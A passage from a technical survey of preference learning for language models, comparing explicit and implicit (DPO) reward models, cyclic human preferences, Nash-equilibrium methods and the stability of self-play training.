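Lin, Seto and colleagues found a smaller difference in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024). The implicit and explicit rewards were about equally accurate on held-out data. On unfamiliar datasets, the explicit reward was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and 7% at most. Most of these datasets contained chat or summaries, so the shift was probably more like a change of wording than a change from chat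 to mathematics. Differences in models and training settings may explain the disagreement about held-out data.

The difference also affected the policies that Lin and colleagues trained. They used each reward to label new responses for two further rounds of DPO on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.09% to 13.86% with the explicit reward, but only to 11.13% with the implicit one.

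### Why a separate reward model can help

In theory, a separate reward model should not help, because it learns only from the comparisons and can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do. Swamy and colleagues prove that training on a learned reward gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly, if optimisation is exact and the two approaches can represent the same rewards.

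Their experiments contradict this prediction. They trained policies and reward models for summarising Reddit posts, starting from the same network and using the same comparisons. They used DPO as the optimiser throughout. In the two-stage version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model chose the best and worst as a new training pair. This version's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher than that of DPO on the original comparisons, whatever fraction of the dataset they used. It also improved a policy that DPO had already trained, without new human data.

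Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations for the difference. Extra gradient steps could not explain it, because both versions took the same number. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, so more model-labelled data was not enough either. The improvement remained when all the original comparisons came from one policy, so the reward model's advantage did not depend on more varied data.

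They favour the explanation that judging a summary may require a simpler function than writing one, and that neural networks may learn simple functions from less data. Training on a simple learned reward then limits the search to policies that are best under some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. This advantage over DPO should disappear with unlimited comparisons.

Two tests supported the explanation. When the task was to write two-word summaries, which should be about as easy to write as to judge, the two-stage version gained at most about 1 point. It gained nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. Judging a summary this way requires knowing the human-written one, and anyone who knew it could copy it.

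Razin and colleagues dispute part of this account. They agree that the difficulty of writing might explain why DPO produces worse policies, but argue that it doesn't explain why implicit rewards are less accurate. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward, yet the same model generated no correct routes. For an implicit reward to identify correct answers, training only has to make them more probable relative to the reference policy, and an answer that becomes 22,000 times as probable can still be too rare to appear.

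The ROUGE-L result also fits Razin and colleagues' explanation. ROUGE-L rewards exact words, so a model that relies on exact words should not be at a disadvantage on it. A better test would use a reward that depends on meaning but for which judging a response is as hard as writing a good one. If the explicit reward still helped, the difficulty of writing could not fully explain its advantage.

### When no score fits

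Explicit and implicit rewards both rank all the responses to a prompt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that people's preferences may contain cycles, which no ranking can represent. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two times in three. No reward can predict all three majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A.

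A group can have cyclic preferences even if every member has a consistent ranking. For example, a third of people might rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds would then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

The Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences badly, and its errors depend on which pairs people compare. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every choice. If the data contain only comparisons of A with B and B with C, the best fit puts A's score 0.69 above B's and B's 0.69 above C's. The model then predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, but two thirds prefer C to A.

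A preference model can store the three probabilities separately. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use one to define a game between two policies:

max over π, min over π': P(π ≻ π'),

where P(π ≻ π') is the probability that people prefer a response from π to one from π'. At a saddle point, called a Nash equilibrium in this literature, the policy wins at least half the time against every other policy. In the cyclic example, a policy that always answers A loses two thirds of the time to one that always answers C. A uniform mix of the three wins exactly half the time against any opponent, and it is the only policy that cannot be beaten.

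Munos and colleagues argue that this solution also changes more smoothly when the population changes. Suppose the first group grows to 34% and the other two shrink to 33%. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best-fitting reward is slightly higher for A than for B or C, so a policy that maximises it always answers A, although 66% of people prefer C to A. The equilibrium barely moves, to 34% A, 32% B and 34% C. A KL penalty removes most of this contrast. If the reference policy is uniform and β is 0.1, the policy trained on the reward answers A 38% of the time, B 33% and C 29%.

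The equilibrium is not clearly better for readers. In the example with equal groups, the uniform mix and a policy that always answers A both give a third of readers their favourite answer on average. The uniform mix spreads these favourites evenly across the groups, while always answering A gives them all to one group.

Even without cyclic preferences, the policy with the highest average score can fail to win the most comparisons. Suppose one policy always gives an answer that scores 1, while another gives an answer that scores 5 a quarter of the time and an answer that scores 0 the rest of the time. The second policy has the higher average, 1.25, but the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will prefer the first policy's answer 55% of the time. This difference matters only if something, such as a KL penalty, stops the policy from always giving the answer that scores 5.

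### Pessimism about preferences

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, play the pessimism game without a score. They keep every preference function that agrees closely with the best fit on the labelled pairs. Leaving out the KL penalties on both policies, the method solves

max over π, min over π', min over P in the permitted set: P(π ≻ π').

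The policy therefore faces two opponents, the least favourable rival policy and the least favourable preference function.

The game without a score requires more from the data than pessimism with a reward does. In the earlier example, the only comparison showed that a beat b, and nobody had compared c. With a as the baseline, a policy that always answered a was safe. In the game without a score, a rival can answer c, and the permitted preference functions include one in which everyone prefers c to a. Only the KL penalty discourages the rival from answering c. The guarantee therefore requires data that cover the best policy against every possible rival.

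Ye and colleagues doubt that a fixed dataset can provide such coverage. They measured an average KL divergence of 456 between the responses of Gemma models with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters. They therefore also developed an online method, in which one policy is designed to win and the other to find informative comparisons. The second policy resembles the adversary in the error game because it directs labelling towards pairs where the preference function may be wrong.

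### Which of these games are still unstable

Games between policies do not need an adversarial reward model, but training can still cycle. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses the symmetry of the preference game to train only one policy. The method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), has the policy play against itself by sampling several of its responses to a prompt and rewarding each by the proportion of the others that it beats.

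In the cyclic example, a policy that gives A too often makes C the most rewarding response, and one that gives C too often makes B the most rewarding. If each step multiplies a response's probability by e raised to its exact win rate, a policy near the uniform mix circles it about every 65 steps and ends each circuit about 35% further away. This is the same gradient rotation that affects a policy and a reward model. The average of all the policies can still converge, but Munos and colleagues note that using it normally means storing past policies, which takes a lot of storage for language models.

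Their own algorithm, Nash-MD, avoids this by training the current policy against a mixture of itself and the initial policy. They prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the KL-penalised game if the algorithm can set each response's probability separately. In the cyclic example, plain self-play spirals outward, but adding a KL penalty of weight 0.01 towards a uniform reference makes it spiral inward.

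Later work suggests that the problem persists for neural networks. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a simple form of self-play converges with high probability, but also finds a possible limit on its stability. The paper therefore adds a proximal-point method, which solves a series of easier games with an extra penalty for moving away from the previous policy.

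*Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) removes the alternation. In its game, one policy π generates an answer y, and a second policy π† takes y as input and generates a revision y'. The second policy is trained to produce a revision that people prefer to y, while the first is trained to produce answers that leave little room for improvement. KL penalties apply to both policies.

For a fixed first answer, the best revision policy is proportional to π_ref(y' | y, x) · exp(P(y' ≻ y | x)/β). Taking logarithms gives the preference probability plus an unknown constant that depends on the first answer. Comparing an answer with itself must give a probability of ½, which determines the constant:

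P(y' ≻ y | x) = ½ + β log( π†(y' | y, x)/π_ref(y' | y, x) ) − β log( π†(y | y, x)/π_ref(y | y, x) ).

Training can fit this expression to existing comparisons. The paper proves that minimising a weighted sum of two supervised losses, one involving both policies and the other only the revision policy, solves the whole min-max problem. Neither player has to adapt to the other during training, so the cycling of self-play does not arise. The trained model can still overfit a small dataset.

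SPIN and SPAC fall between these cases. Each round minimises an ordinary loss, but the next round's data come from the new policy, so the policy can overshoot from round to round.

Stability on fixed data is also weak evidence of stability in online training. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, studied SimPO, a variant of DPO whose implicit reward needs no reference policy. They showed that, apart from a length correction and a fixed margin, its objective corresponds to reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness instead of the KL penalty. SimPO works well on fixed data, but when they trained policies online with the same kind of bonus and an explicit reward, models of all three sizes overoptimised at a learning rate that worked well with a KL penalty. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised even at much lower rates.

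### How common cycles are

The case for abandoning reward functions depends partly on how often real preferences form cycles, and there is little evidence on this. Ye and colleagues cite psychological studies of inconsistent choices, and Munos and colleagues say the question has long been studied. Neither group measures how often cycles occur in the comparisons that developers use to train language models.

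Ye and colleagues also point out that Bradley–Terry reward models predict only about 70% of human choices. This is weak evidence of cyclic preferences, because people also disagree, as the InstructGPT contractors often did, and this limits how accurate any model can be, whether or not it assigns scores.

Most preference datasets cannot reveal whether people's preferences form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A cycle needs at least three responses, so a prompt with only two cannot show one. When a contractor ranks several responses, as in InstructGPT, the ranking cannot contain a cycle. Collecting one judgement on each of three pairs would not be enough either, because a quarter of such triples would look cyclic even if people liked all three responses equally and chose at random. About 100 judgements per pair would distinguish a preference of two in three from an even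 split.

A preference model may be more accurate than a Bradley–Terry reward model for reasons unrelated to cycles. Ye and colleagues trained both on the same comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the preference model was 94.8% accurate on reasoning, and the Bradley–Terry model was 87.8% accurate. The two were within 2 points of each other on chat and safety. The preference model takes both answers as input together, which may make a mistake in one of them easier to detect.

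### What developers can do with a separate score

A separate reward model is easier to repair than an implicit one. Developers can attack it with Adv-RM, edit its final weights with HARVE, or read the coefficients of a simple reward such as PARED, and then train a new policy on the corrected version. They can attack an implicit reward too, but its weights are also a policy's weights, so any correction changes that policy's answers. They can correct a preference model separately from the policy, but its errors involve pairs of responses, so there are more cases to check.

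An explicit reward is also convenient to reuse. Choosing the best of 64 responses with an explicit reward model requires scoring each response once. An implicit reward requires computing each response's probability under two language models. With a preference model, comparing every pair would take 2,016 comparisons. A knockout tournament takes only 63, but if the preferences are cyclic, the winner depends on how the responses are paired.

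A separate reward model takes memory and training time, though it may not need to be large. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy.

Developers can also use a preference model to score responses by measuring how often each one beats a fixed set of others. This again imposes a ranking, which depends on the set. In the cyclic example, C comes first if the set contains only A, and A comes first if it contains only B.
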